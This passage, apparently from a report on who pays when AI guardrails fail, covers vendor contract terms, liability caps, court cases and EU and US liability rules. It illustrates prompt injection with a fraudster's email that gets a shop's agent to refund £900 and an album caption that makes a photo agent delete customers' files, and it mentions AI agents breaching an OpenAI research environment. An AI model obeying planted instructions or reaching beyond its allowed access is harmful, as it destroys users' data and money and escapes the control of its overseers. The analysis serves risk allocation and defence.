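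SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the vendor Cequence Security, in which 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this. Cequence has an interest in such a result, and the survey doesn't show that guardrails caused the confidence. Even so, companies this confident could easily overestimate what their guardrails do, and when they do, cheap protection can reduce safety.

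### Harms that deployers don't pay for

A deployer will normally pay for protection only up to the amount it expects to save. Suppose a filter that costs $50,000 a year would prevent $20,000 in annual losses to the deployer and $200,000 in annual losses to strangers. Society would benefit if the deployer bought the filter, but the deployer would lose $30,000 a year. Economists call the strangers' loss an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction.

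Prompt injection often hurts the deployer directly, so vendors have plenty of customers for protection against it. OpenAI's guide for companies covers similar threats, including stolen permissions, leaks of sensitive data and runaway agents, which mainly threaten the company's own systems and information. Misuse can hurt outsiders instead. If someone uses a company's chatbot to write software that attacks a hospital, the hospital bears most of the damage, and it has no contract with the deployer, the developer or the vendor.

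The deployer may still care about its reputation, or fear a lawsuit or fine. In Tsoy's model, such costs would make b larger. If they raised bA from 9 to 36 with λ at 1, total safety would increase from 3 to 6. The developer would still contribute 2, while each deployer would add 4 instead of 1. Making deployers pay for more of the harm would therefore raise demand for guardrails, but it wouldn't necessarily make the developer do more.

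Tsoy also considers consumer harm that companies don't pay for. Counting this harm doesn't always justify more spending on safety. This spending lowers deployers' accident costs, so they sell more, and greater use brings more of the harm that safety spending can't prevent. Whether more spending is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the harm it can prevent.

The people at risk can buy some protection. A hospital can pay a security company to defend its network, whether a person or an AI system wrote the attack. In an open letter, OpenAI asked security companies to help lead the defence against AI-enabled attacks and to make their tools available to operators of critical infrastructure. This creates business for security vendors, but potential victims pay to stop attacks that model developers might have prevented for less. Most people can't buy effective protection against some harms,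 such as an epidemic.

Risks inside the developer create even less demand for vendors' products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes a danger that arose within OpenAI, which said it was continuing to invest in network isolation, monitoring and access controls. A bank's guardrail inspects only the bank's own traffic, so it couldn't have stopped such a breach, and the bank would have had little reason to pay for a product that could.

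A vendor could sell protection to the developers instead, but there are only a few of them. Developers also have the staff to build their own protection and good reasons to keep outsiders away from their most secret research. If a developer cut back on this work, deployers probably would not buy a replacement, so the top-up that keeps total safety from falling in Tsoy's model would be missing.

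## Who pays under the contracts when protections fail?

When an attack gets past both the model's own safeguards and a third-party guardrail, the deployer usually bears most of the loss. Its suppliers don't promise to stop every attack, and their standard contracts typically cap each supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

### The chain of contracts

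The kettle shop has one contract with each customer, one with the model developer and one with its AI security vendor. The developer and the vendor usually have no contract with each other about the shop's agent. If a fraudster's email gets past both the model and the filter, the shop has to claim against each supplier separately, and each can blame the other. A customer whose data leaks has a contract only with the shop, so any claim against the suppliers would rest on general law.

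Five kinds of contract term determine most of what the shop can recover. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it works as its manual describes. A disclaimer states that the supplier makes no such promise. A liability cap limits the total that one side can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from specified claims, usually claims by outsiders. An exclusion of indirect loss prevents recovery of some kinds of loss, whatever the amount. If the agent refunds £900 to a thief, the £900 is a direct loss, but the sales the shop loses when customers hear about the theft are usually indirect.

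### What AI security vendors promise

HiddenLayer sells guardrails, scanning and attack testing for AI systems. In its *Master Terms* (2026), the company warrants that its products will substantially match their documentation. Marketing materials don't count as documentation, so the warranty doesn't cover a detection rate in an advertisement. HiddenLayer also disclaims any warranty that its products will detect or prevent all attacks.

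HiddenLayer's *Product Specific Terms* (2026) describe its runtime guardrail as "designed to detect and respond to adversarial attacks", so one missed attack probably wouldn't breach the warranty. A product that never checked tool calls might, because the same terms list tool calls among the things the product monitors.

The customer sets the blocking rules and thresholds, and HiddenLayer accepts no liability for what the guardrail does or fails to do as a result. It can blame the shop's settings both when the filter misses an attack and when it blocks an honest shopper. HiddenLayer also treats anything an attacker sends through the customer's systems as the customer's own content and holds the customer solely responsible for it. In the kettle case, that would include the fraudster's email.

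Cisco's *Offer Description AI Defense* (2025) similarly says that Cisco has made commercially reasonable efforts to build effective protection but doesn't warrant that the product will stop every attack. The customer has to choose the guardrails and keep their settings up to date.

Mindgard sells red-teaming, so its product can fail by overlooking a weakness. Mindgard's *End User License Agreement* (2026) warrants that the software will match its specifications for the first 90 days. If it doesn't, Mindgard must try to fix it, and after 30 days without a fix the customer can cancel and get a partial refund. The warranty doesn't cover problems caused by using the software with products Mindgard hasn't authorised.

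Mindgard doesn't guarantee that its test results are complete or accurate, and it accepts no liability for losses caused by relying on them. If the shop launched its agent after a clean test report and then lost £900, it probably couldn't recover any of the money from Mindgard, even though the loss is far below the cap.

SafePrompt sells a prompt-injection filter. Under its *Terms of Service*, a customer harmed by an injection that got past the filter can recover at most $100 or what the customer paid in the past 12 months, whichever is greater.

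None of these four vendors warrants a particular miss rate in these terms. Cisco also forbids customers to publish performance results without its written permission, and Mindgard forbids them to benchmark its product. Mindgard caps its own liability but not the customer's liability for breaking that rule. In principle, a customer that benchmarked the product could owe Mindgard more than Mindgard would owe the customer for a faulty product.

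### What model developers promise

OpenAI warrants in its services agreement that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include no performance warranty. Anthropic's customers have to decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should check it first.

| Supplier | Performance warranty | Liability cap | Indemnity for the customer |
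| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenLayer | Products substantially match their documentation | 12 months' fees, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence | Intellectual property claims, apparently within the cap |
| Mindgard | Software matches its specifications for 90 days | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims, outside the cap |
| OpenAI | Services match their documentation | 12 months' payments, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence | Intellectual property claims, outside the cap |
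| Anthropic | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims, outside the cap |

The OpenAI terms in the table date from May 2025. A version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap and the exclusion of indirect loss, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

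All four suppliers exclude liability for indirect loss. OpenAI makes an exception if it breaks its own security or confidentiality commitments, so a deployer could then claim for lost business. But the cap still applies, so the deployer would recover no more than a year's payments.

The deployer may also have to pay the developer. OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to their applications, and the cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. If someone harmed by the shop's agent sued OpenAI, the shop might have to cover OpenAI's losses. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, covering claims about the customer's inputs and certain kinds of misuse.

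A version of the agreement that the US government approved in April 2026 keeps OpenAI's warranty and cap but drops the customer's indemnity. Private companies may find it harder to get the indemnity removed, because they can't cite the legal limits that generally prevent US agencies from promising open-ended indemnities.

### An indemnity that depends on safety features

OpenAI's indemnity also covers claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer loses this protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. A customer that switches off OpenAI's filter because an outside vendor's works better could therefore lose the indemnity.

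Adding an outside guardrail could also put the indemnity at risk. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply where the customer has modified the output or used it in combination with another company's products. If a guardrail removes a card number from a reply, OpenAI could argue that this modified the output and the exclusion applies, even if the card number had nothing to do with the copyright claim. It is unclear whether an arbitrator would agree. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination.

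These indemnities wouldn't cover an ordinary data leak, which isn't an intellectual property claim. In *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, the lawyers Forrest and Gressel warn that when a product combines several models, a company's indemnity may cover only one of them. They also say the market has no standard terms for AI indemnities.

### Where the 88% and 17% figures come from

In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% warrant that their products match their documentation. These figures, which often appear in discussions of AI contracts, are based on data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. State of AI, an online collection of statistics, dates them to March 2025.

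Mack doesn't give the size of her sample, which she describes as "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors." She thanks TermScout for access to data from thousands of IT services agreements, but that isn't the size of the AI sample. The figures cover AI vendors in general, so they may not describe AI security vendors well. For example, HiddenLayer and Mindgard, which both sell AI security, give the kind of warranty that Mack found in only 17% of contracts.

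Mack also compares AI contracts with ordinary contracts for online software. Caps on the vendor's liability appear in 88% of AI contracts and 81% of online software contracts, a gap that may mean little because the sample size is unknown. The difference in documentation warranties is much larger, with 17% of AI contracts including one compared with 42% of online software contracts.

The 17% figure is easy to misread because Mack reports it twice, once for AI vendors that warrant compliance with documentation and once for those that commit to obeying all applicable laws. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) uses it for regulatory compliance, while other articles use it for documentation. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* lists the documentation question as whether the vendor warrants that its services will comply with "documentation or specifications". National Law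 Review also says that liability caps are often a month's fees, which Mack's article doesn't mention. HiddenLayer, Mindgard, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish caps of twelve months' fees.

Liability caps of about a year's fees were common before most guardrail vendors existed. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) found that typical caps ranged from 12 months' fees to a higher amount tied to fees, and that more were near the lower end. AI security vendors seem to have adopted the usual terms for business software.

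### A $5 million loss

Suppose an agent leaks customer records and the deployer loses $5 million through investigation costs, compensation and lost business. Over the past year, the deployer paid its AI security vendor $120,000 and its model developer $400,000, and each contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI security vendor | $120,000 | 2.4% |
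| Model developer | $400,000 | 8.0% |
| Deployer | $4,480,000 | 89.6% |

Even if both suppliers pay in full, the deployer recovers only $520,000, which is about 10% of its loss and equal to what it paid them during the year.

The deployer will probably recover less than the caps allow, since it must first show that the supplier broke a promise. If it had a 30% chance of recovering the vendor's full cap and a 10% chance of recovering the developer's, it would recover $76,000 on average, before legal costs.

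Excluding indirect loss makes little difference to a loss this large. If $2 million of it were lost business, the remaining $3 million would still be far above both caps. The exclusion matters more for small losses. If a leak cost $100,000, of which $80,000 was lost business, the deployer could claim only $20,000.

Buying more protection doesn't raise the possible recovery much either. A second guardrail costing $120,000 a year would raise the maximum from $520,000 to $640,000, although it might also prevent the leak.

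The deployer may have promised its own customers more than it can recover from its suppliers. Suppose the deployer is a payroll company that agreed to pay a bank up to $3 million in compensation after a data leak. If it owes the full amount and recovers $520,000 from its suppliers, it must cover the remaining $2.48 million, perhaps partly from insurance.

### Arguments about low caps

One argument for low caps is that a vendor can't control how customers use its product. The shop decides which text reaches the filter and whether the agent can refund £900 for a £40 kettle. If the vendor had to pay for every theft, it would partly be paying for the shop's failure to set a refund limit, and the shop would have less reason to set one.

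Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* explains that vendors also argue unlimited liability is out of proportion to their fees. If a customer had a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million, full compensation would cost the vendor an average of $50,000 a year, or more than 40% of a $120,000 fee. Customers with little to lose might prefer a cheaper product with a low cap on liability.

A single failure could also harm many customers at once. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers paying $120,000 a year each, for annual revenue of $24 million. If a new attack costs 50 of them $5 million each, their losses come to $250 million, more than ten years of the vendor's revenue. If the contracts cap liability at one year's fees, the vendor would owe those customers at most $6 million. Without caps, it would probably go bankrupt and pay only a fraction of the claims.

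The law firm Pinsent Masons draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In its *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, Luke Scanlon says an AI failure may be systemic rather than isolated, which increases the possible losses and supports stronger protection for customers.

The main argument against low caps is that the vendor has little at stake when its product fails. Suppose the vendor could cut the yearly chance of the 50-customer failure from 2% to 1% by spending $500,000 a year on better testing. Its customers' expected losses would fall by $2.5 million a year, but its own expected payments would fall by only $60,000. The vendor might still do the testing to protect its reputation, but customers often can't tell which product failed or how a rival's product would have performed.

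The danger of simultaneous losses is a good reason to have some cap, but not necessarily a cap of one year's fees. With a cap of three years' fees, the vendor in the example would owe at most $18 million. That would be a serious loss, but it is less than the vendor's annual revenue, and the vendor would have three times as much reason to prevent the failure.

### Proposals for better terms

Morgan Lewis, another law firm, proposes giving each risk to the party best able to control it. The proposal concerns work that suppliers produce with AI, such as software and reports, but it also suits guardrails. The vendor would be responsible for a filter that didn't meet the agreed specification. The shop would be responsible for text it failed to send to the filter and for any agreed safeguard it skipped, such as having a person approve large refunds.

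Assigning the loss is difficult because both sides could often have prevented it. If the filter missed an attack it should have caught and the shop had set no refund limit, either the vendor or the shop could have prevented the theft. The contract would have to specify how they share the loss, and the shop would need good logs to show what happened.

Morgan Lewis also suggests keeping the general cap for ordinary defects and setting higher caps for specific risks, such as breaches of confidentiality or data protection. Pinsent Masons makes a similar proposal for banks, insurers and investment firms, in which a supplier could face greater liability for crossing a customer's "red lines" on the use of AI after agreeing to them. Scanlon gives the example of a supplier that uses a customer's data to train general models after promising not to. He says such breaches increasingly fall outside the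 standard cap or under a higher "super-cap".

If both suppliers in the $5 million example had accepted a super-cap for data leaks of five times their annual fees, the most the deployer could recover would rise from $520,000 to $2.6 million, or 52% of its loss. The deployer would still have to show that each supplier had broken the relevant promise.

Deployers usually have to ask for such terms. Legal Evolution found a second, usually higher, cap in more than 32% of negotiated agreements but in just over 6% of vendors' standard forms. A small shop that accepts terms online is unlikely to get one. Even a large supplier may be reluctant to offer more than it can recover from its own model developer. Pinsent Masons therefore advises customers to ask for the developer's terms too, and says that a supplier unable to pass on enough protection may have to bear the risk itself.

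National Law Review recommends asking for performance guarantees with measurable targets. For a guardrail, the contract would have to name the test, the miss rate and the false positive rate. For example, a vendor could promise to miss no more than 10% of an agreed set of attacks while flagging no more than 0.5% of harmless messages, and to refund part of the fee for any month it missed either target. The deployer could then claim a refund without proving which protection's failure had caused a particular loss. The refund would cover very little of a $5 million leak, but it would give the vendor a reason to fix a weak filter before a leak happened.

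## Who is liable in law?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI security vendor is liable for an attack its guardrail missed. Judges will have to reason from older cases about security contractors, faulty software and chatbots. In the EU they will also have a new product liability law, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Who is liable depends heavily on who is claiming. In the kettle case, the deployer is the shop, which can claim under its contracts with its suppliers. The shop's customer, such as someone whose address the agent leaked, has no contract with those suppliers. A stranger, such as a hospital attacked with software that the shop's chatbot wrote, has no contract with either the shop or its suppliers.

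### Three grounds for a claim

A negligence claimant has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss as a result. A missed attack doesn't prove carelessness, since even a carefully built filter misses some. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for lost money alone, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. A deployer that has lost only money will therefore usually have to rely on its contracts, which cap what it can recover.

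In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show carelessness. US courts disagree about whether software is a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

The third ground is failure to prevent harm that someone else caused. Most guardrail claims would rest on this ground, because the attacker does the damage and the vendor only fails to stop it. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. *In re* (2020), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Maryland in the litigation over Marriott's data breach, describes how state courts have ruled on such claims. Maryland's highest court refused to make a tavern pay the victims of a drunk driver it had served, but Connecticut's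 highest court held that the owner of a car park owed a duty to a person attacked there by a third party.

### Accenture and Marriott's guests

The Marriott ruling is the closest thing to a decision about a guardrail vendor. Starwood, a hotel group, hired Accenture in 2009 to run much of its IT. Accenture's work included setting firewall policies, monitoring alarms and raising alerts about suspicious activity. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016. In 2018, Marriott announced that hackers had been taking data from Starwood's reservation database for more than four years. The breach affected at least 383 million guest records, including almost 24 million passport numbers. Guests sued Marriott and Accenture.

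Accenture argued that it had no contract with the guests, that they had lost only money, and that it had no duty to control hackers. In October 2020 the court refused to dismiss the negligence claims. At that stage it had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether Accenture had been careless. Neither side had cited an earlier case about a contractor hired specifically to protect the claimants' data.

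The court reached the same result under three states' laws, for different reasons. Under Maryland law, the guests needed a connection to Accenture close enough to stand in for a contract. They alleged that Accenture's contract named Starwood's guests among the people whose data Accenture would protect, and required at least reasonable care. The court thought this was enough. It answered the objection about hackers by finding a duty in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices.

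Under Connecticut law, courts consider whether recognising a duty would make people safer. The court thought a duty would give Accenture a reason to "up its game", particularly as Marriott hadn't brought its own claim against Accenture. Florida law recognises a duty where a company's conduct creates a foreseeable risk. If the claimant has lost only money, there must also be some link between the claimant and the company.

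The case has since been about procedure more than duty. The trial court let guests sue as classes, but the classes against Accenture would have settled only two elements of negligence. Accenture's lawyer, Devin Anderson, told Litigation Daily's *Litigator of the Week* (2025) that this could have led to millions of separate trials over injury, causation and damages. In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, undid the classes in *Maldini v. Marriott International Inc* (2025) because members of Starwood's loyalty programme had agreed not to bring class actions. *Terms and Conditions WILL Apply*, an account of the case by the law firm Ellis & Winters, advises lawyers not to take such clauses for granted. A guest who has lost a few hundred dollars is unlikely to sue alone, so a deployer's terms with its customers can also protect its suppliers.

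Marriott settled the city of Chicago's claims in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Marriott Settles with Chicago in Litigation Over Data Breach* (2025). MLex's *Plaintiffs drop claims against Accenture in Marriott data breach case* may describe only how Accenture's parent company left the case earlier. The question of whether Accenture was careless seems never to have gone to trial.

The ruling would help a deployer's customers most against a vendor that runs the monitoring itself and has promised in writing to protect them. A vendor has a better defence if it only supplies software that the deployer configures, and its contract disclaims any promise to stop every attack. The ruling would help a stranger such as the hospital much less, because the hospital, unlike the guests, isn't part of a known group. Florida law may be the most useful to strangers. The court discussed a Florida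 decision that distinguished careless security around anthrax from careless security around cars, which created no duty to someone hurt by a stolen car. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might be closer to the anthrax example, but no court seems to have decided that.

A claimant who is owed a duty must still connect the loss to the defendant. *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Maryland dismissed claims over a 2025 attack on Healthcare Interactive, a technology provider. Six of the 17 named plaintiffs described specific harms, but none gave enough detail to tie those harms to the breach or to information the company held.

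### Clients that sue their security suppliers

Two well-known disputes involved the security firm Trustwave. In 2013 the casino operator Affinity Gaming hired Trustwave to investigate a breach of its payment card systems. Affinity sued in 2015, alleging that Trustwave had wrongly reported the breach as contained and that a second security firm had found otherwise. In 2018 two insurers sued Trustwave to recover $30 million they had paid to the payment company Heartland after hackers stole Heartland's card data. Before the theft, Trustwave had certified that Heartland met the card industry's security standard.

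Neither suit appears to have produced a judgment on whether Trustwave's work was careless. The suits are a closer analogy for red-teaming than for filtering, because both clients received an assurance that turned out to be wrong. A deployer that launched an agent after a clean test report could make a similar complaint, subject to the limits in the tester's contract.

Insurers now have a clearer route to recovering cyber losses from software vendors in Delaware. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, reports that the state's Supreme Court revived two suits by insurers against the software company Blackbaud in February 2026. The insurers want to recover their policyholders' losses from a ransomware attack, and the court held that they had adequately alleged a breach of contract. A vendor could therefore face one large claim covering the losses of many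 deployers, each of which might have thought its own loss too small to pursue.

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over damage caused by a security product itself. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 led Delta to cancel 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. The judge considered this allegation sufficient at a stage when courts read complaints generously, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. She also allowed a claim that CrowdStrike had entered Delta's computers without permission.

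Reports disagree about which of Delta's other claims against CrowdStrike survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out the fraud, product liability and deceptive practices claims, and suggests that the contract will cap any damages. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* says all the claims went ahead except two that Delta had withdrawn. The case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict.

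Gross negligence matters to guardrail buyers because some liability caps, including HiddenLayer's and OpenAI's, don't apply to it. A vendor that sent every customer an untested update might lose its cap, but a vendor that tested its filter normally and then missed a new kind of attack would probably keep it.

Delta's passengers had less success against CrowdStrike than Delta did. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed the passengers' class action because federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld a ruling for CrowdStrike, apparently in the same case, without giving reasons. Because the dismissal was based on airline law, it is little guide to how a court would treat claims by a shop's customers.

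### When a supplier or a chatbot acts for the deployer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers, arguing that it was their "agent" under US discrimination law (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). "Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent.

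In 2024 a federal court in California let the case against Workday proceed. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that employers could have delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting or advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). It has since approved notice to potential class members and ordered Workday to produce its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that a June 2026 ruling also let some disability claims continue. One theory behind those claims is that the software relied on signs such as gaps in employment, which may correlate with a medical condition. There appears to be no final judgment.

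An ordinary injection filter doesn't make hiring decisions, so *Mobley* probably doesn't apply to it. The case would matter more to a vendor whose product makes decisions about people, for example by automatically rejecting job applications that appear to contain hidden instructions. If its false positives fell mostly on one ethnic group, the vendor could face a similar claim. The argument also depends on discrimination statutes that cover agents, and many other laws don't.

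In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

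The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning should apply to similar cases elsewhere. A customer who relies on what a company's chatbot says doesn't need to find out which supplier's filter should have caught the mistake. The tribunal didn't have to consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from the chatbot's maker, and a claim for C$650 would hardly have been worth bringing.

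### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 will make it easier for some victims to claim against a software company. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. A filter first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if an update changed it substantially.

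Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and its developer is a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, so a photo-storage company that relied on an abandoned free filter couldn't shift liability to the volunteers who wrote it.

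One provision of the directive seems to fit guardrails closely. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The directive's example is a smoke alarm.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. No one who knows the field expects a filter to stop every prompt injection, so a missed attack is not necessarily a defect. Vendors will point to their disclaimers, but under its rules a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A filter also isn't defective just because a better one exists. A court will have to decide what miss rate people are entitled to expect, and there is no accepted test to help it.

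If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the maker of the product or the maker of the component. A model and a filter inside a consumer service would plausibly both count as components. A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the instructions the component maker received. A filter vendor could use this defence if the deployer never sent the filter the text that contained the attack.

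A company can't reduce what it owes the injured person by pointing to the attacker's part in the harm or to a liability cap in a contract. It can escape liability if the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. A vendor might try this after a completely new attack. The defence would be weaker if researchers had already published the attack, because the test is what anyone could have known, not what the vendor knew.

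The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and has to presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

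**Small software firms.** A company that pays the injured person can normally recover some of the money from others who are liable, but it can agree in advance not to pursue a small maker of software components. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly. EU rules generally define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Size is measured when the component goes on the market and includes linked companies, so a startup bought by a security platform would normally not qualify for components it releases after the purchase.

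The directive's main limit is what it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these kinds of harm:

| Harm | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses it for work |
| Lost money with no other damage | No |
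| Leaked data, invasion of privacy or discrimination | No |

The kettle shop could not use the directive to recover its £900, because it is a company and lost only money. A customer whose address leaked would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. The directive therefore does not cover most of the losses that guardrail vendors advertise protection against, including fraud and leaks. It will matter more as agents gain control of people's files, homes and medical devices.

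### Written agreements under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but leaves compensation mostly to other laws. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 25 requires the company responsible for such a system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act.

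This rule would cover a guardrail inside a high-risk system. The supplier might, for example, have to disclose how it tested the filter and give access to its logs. The agreement needn't say who pays for a loss. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The kettle shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so its vendor would owe the shop nothing under Article 25.

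These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The delay also affects liability, because under the product liability directive a court presumes a defect if a product can't record what the law requires it to record. High-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs, but until that duty applies, a claimant can't use a lack of logging to invoke the presumption.

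### US rules

The United States appears to have no general federal statute on who pays for harm caused by AI, so most claims depend on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. Utah's narrower rule prevents companies in consumer protection cases from defending themselves by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. Both rules have much the same effect as *Moffatt*.

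A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans certain intentional misuses of AI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so victims cannot sue under it. But it can protect a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, which gives deployers a legal reason to pay for such testing.

The FTC also confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed two model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations, and it has reportedly asked for documents about their safeguards. The investigation could affect private claims, although it isn't a finding of wrongdoing and doesn't compensate anyone. The Marriott court based Accenture's duty in Maryland partly on the statute that the FTC enforces, so if the FTC decided that some safeguard was the minimum a developer must provide, claimants would probably cite that decision in court.

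### A case in which three protections fail

Suppose a photo-storage company in the EU offers an agent that removes duplicate pictures. An attacker shares an album with customers and hides in a caption an instruction to delete all their files. The filter scores the caption as harmless, and the model follows the instruction. The company has given the agent permission to delete files permanently without asking. Two hundred customers lose their family photographs, and each spends €1,000 recovering copies from old phones and disks, for a total of €200,000.

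Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular failure.

| Failure | Would the photos have survived without it? | Records that would show this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model obeyed the caption | Yes | The exact text it received, its version and the deletion request |
| The filter missed the caption | Yes, if the company had set it to block and not only to raise alerts | The text it received, its score, the threshold and the version |
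| The agent could delete without asking | Yes, if customers would have refused | The agent's permissions that day, who had set them and any approvals |

All three failures pass the test, because any one of the protections would have stopped the attack. No defendant can escape by arguing that another should have stopped it. This can change if the records show that the filter scored the caption 0.7 and that the company had raised the threshold from the vendor's recommended 0.5 to 0.9. In that case, the filter recognised the attack, and the company's setting let it through.

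The records are in different places, and some may no longer exist. The developer may have the model's reasoning, but may have kept nothing if the customer has zero data retention. The vendor may have updated its filter since the attack, so rerunning the caption would test a different product. A model can also respond differently to the same text, so one repeat proves little. Repeating the test many times would give at least a rough idea of how vulnerable the model was, for example if it followed the caption's instructions in 30 of 100 attempts.

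Negligence also raises the harder question of whether a careful company would have prevented the harm. Suppose the vendor was careless, but even carefully built filters catch only 40% of attacks like this one. The photographs would probably have gone anyway, so the claim against the vendor would fail in a court that requires causation to be more likely than not. If careful filters catch 90%, the claim could succeed. It is also weaker if good filters tend to miss the same attacks, as Yang found with models acting as judges. Oddly, vendors seem to be safer from lawsuits under this test when their whole industry's products are weak.

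The photo company has no such excuse. It could have required the customer's approval for every deletion, which would have paused each one whatever the caption said. Its failure is the easiest to prove and was among the cheapest to prevent, so a court that divides the loss by fault may well give it the largest share.

Suppose the shares are 60% for the photo company, 25% for the vendor and 15% for the developer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the customers bear the risk that a defendant can't pay. Under joint liability, the customers can collect the full damages from any liable defendant, which then has to recover the other defendants' shares from them.

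| Rule and circumstances | Photo company pays | Vendor pays | Developer pays | Customers receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate shares | €120,000 | €50,000 | €30,000 | €200,000 |
| Separate shares, vendor bankrupt | €120,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €150,000 |
| Separate shares, half the fault assigned to the attacker | €60,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 | €100,000 |
| Joint liability, vendor bankrupt | €160,000 | €0 | €40,000 | €200,000 |
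| Joint liability, customers sue only the photo company, which has agreed not to pursue a small vendor | €170,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €200,000 |

The fourth row assumes that the remaining two companies split the vendor's share in proportion to their own shares. The EU directive uses joint liability and would cover these photographs, since the customers don't use them for work. Under the directive, the companies' liability to the customers doesn't depend on fault, and national law determines how the companies finally split the damages among themselves.

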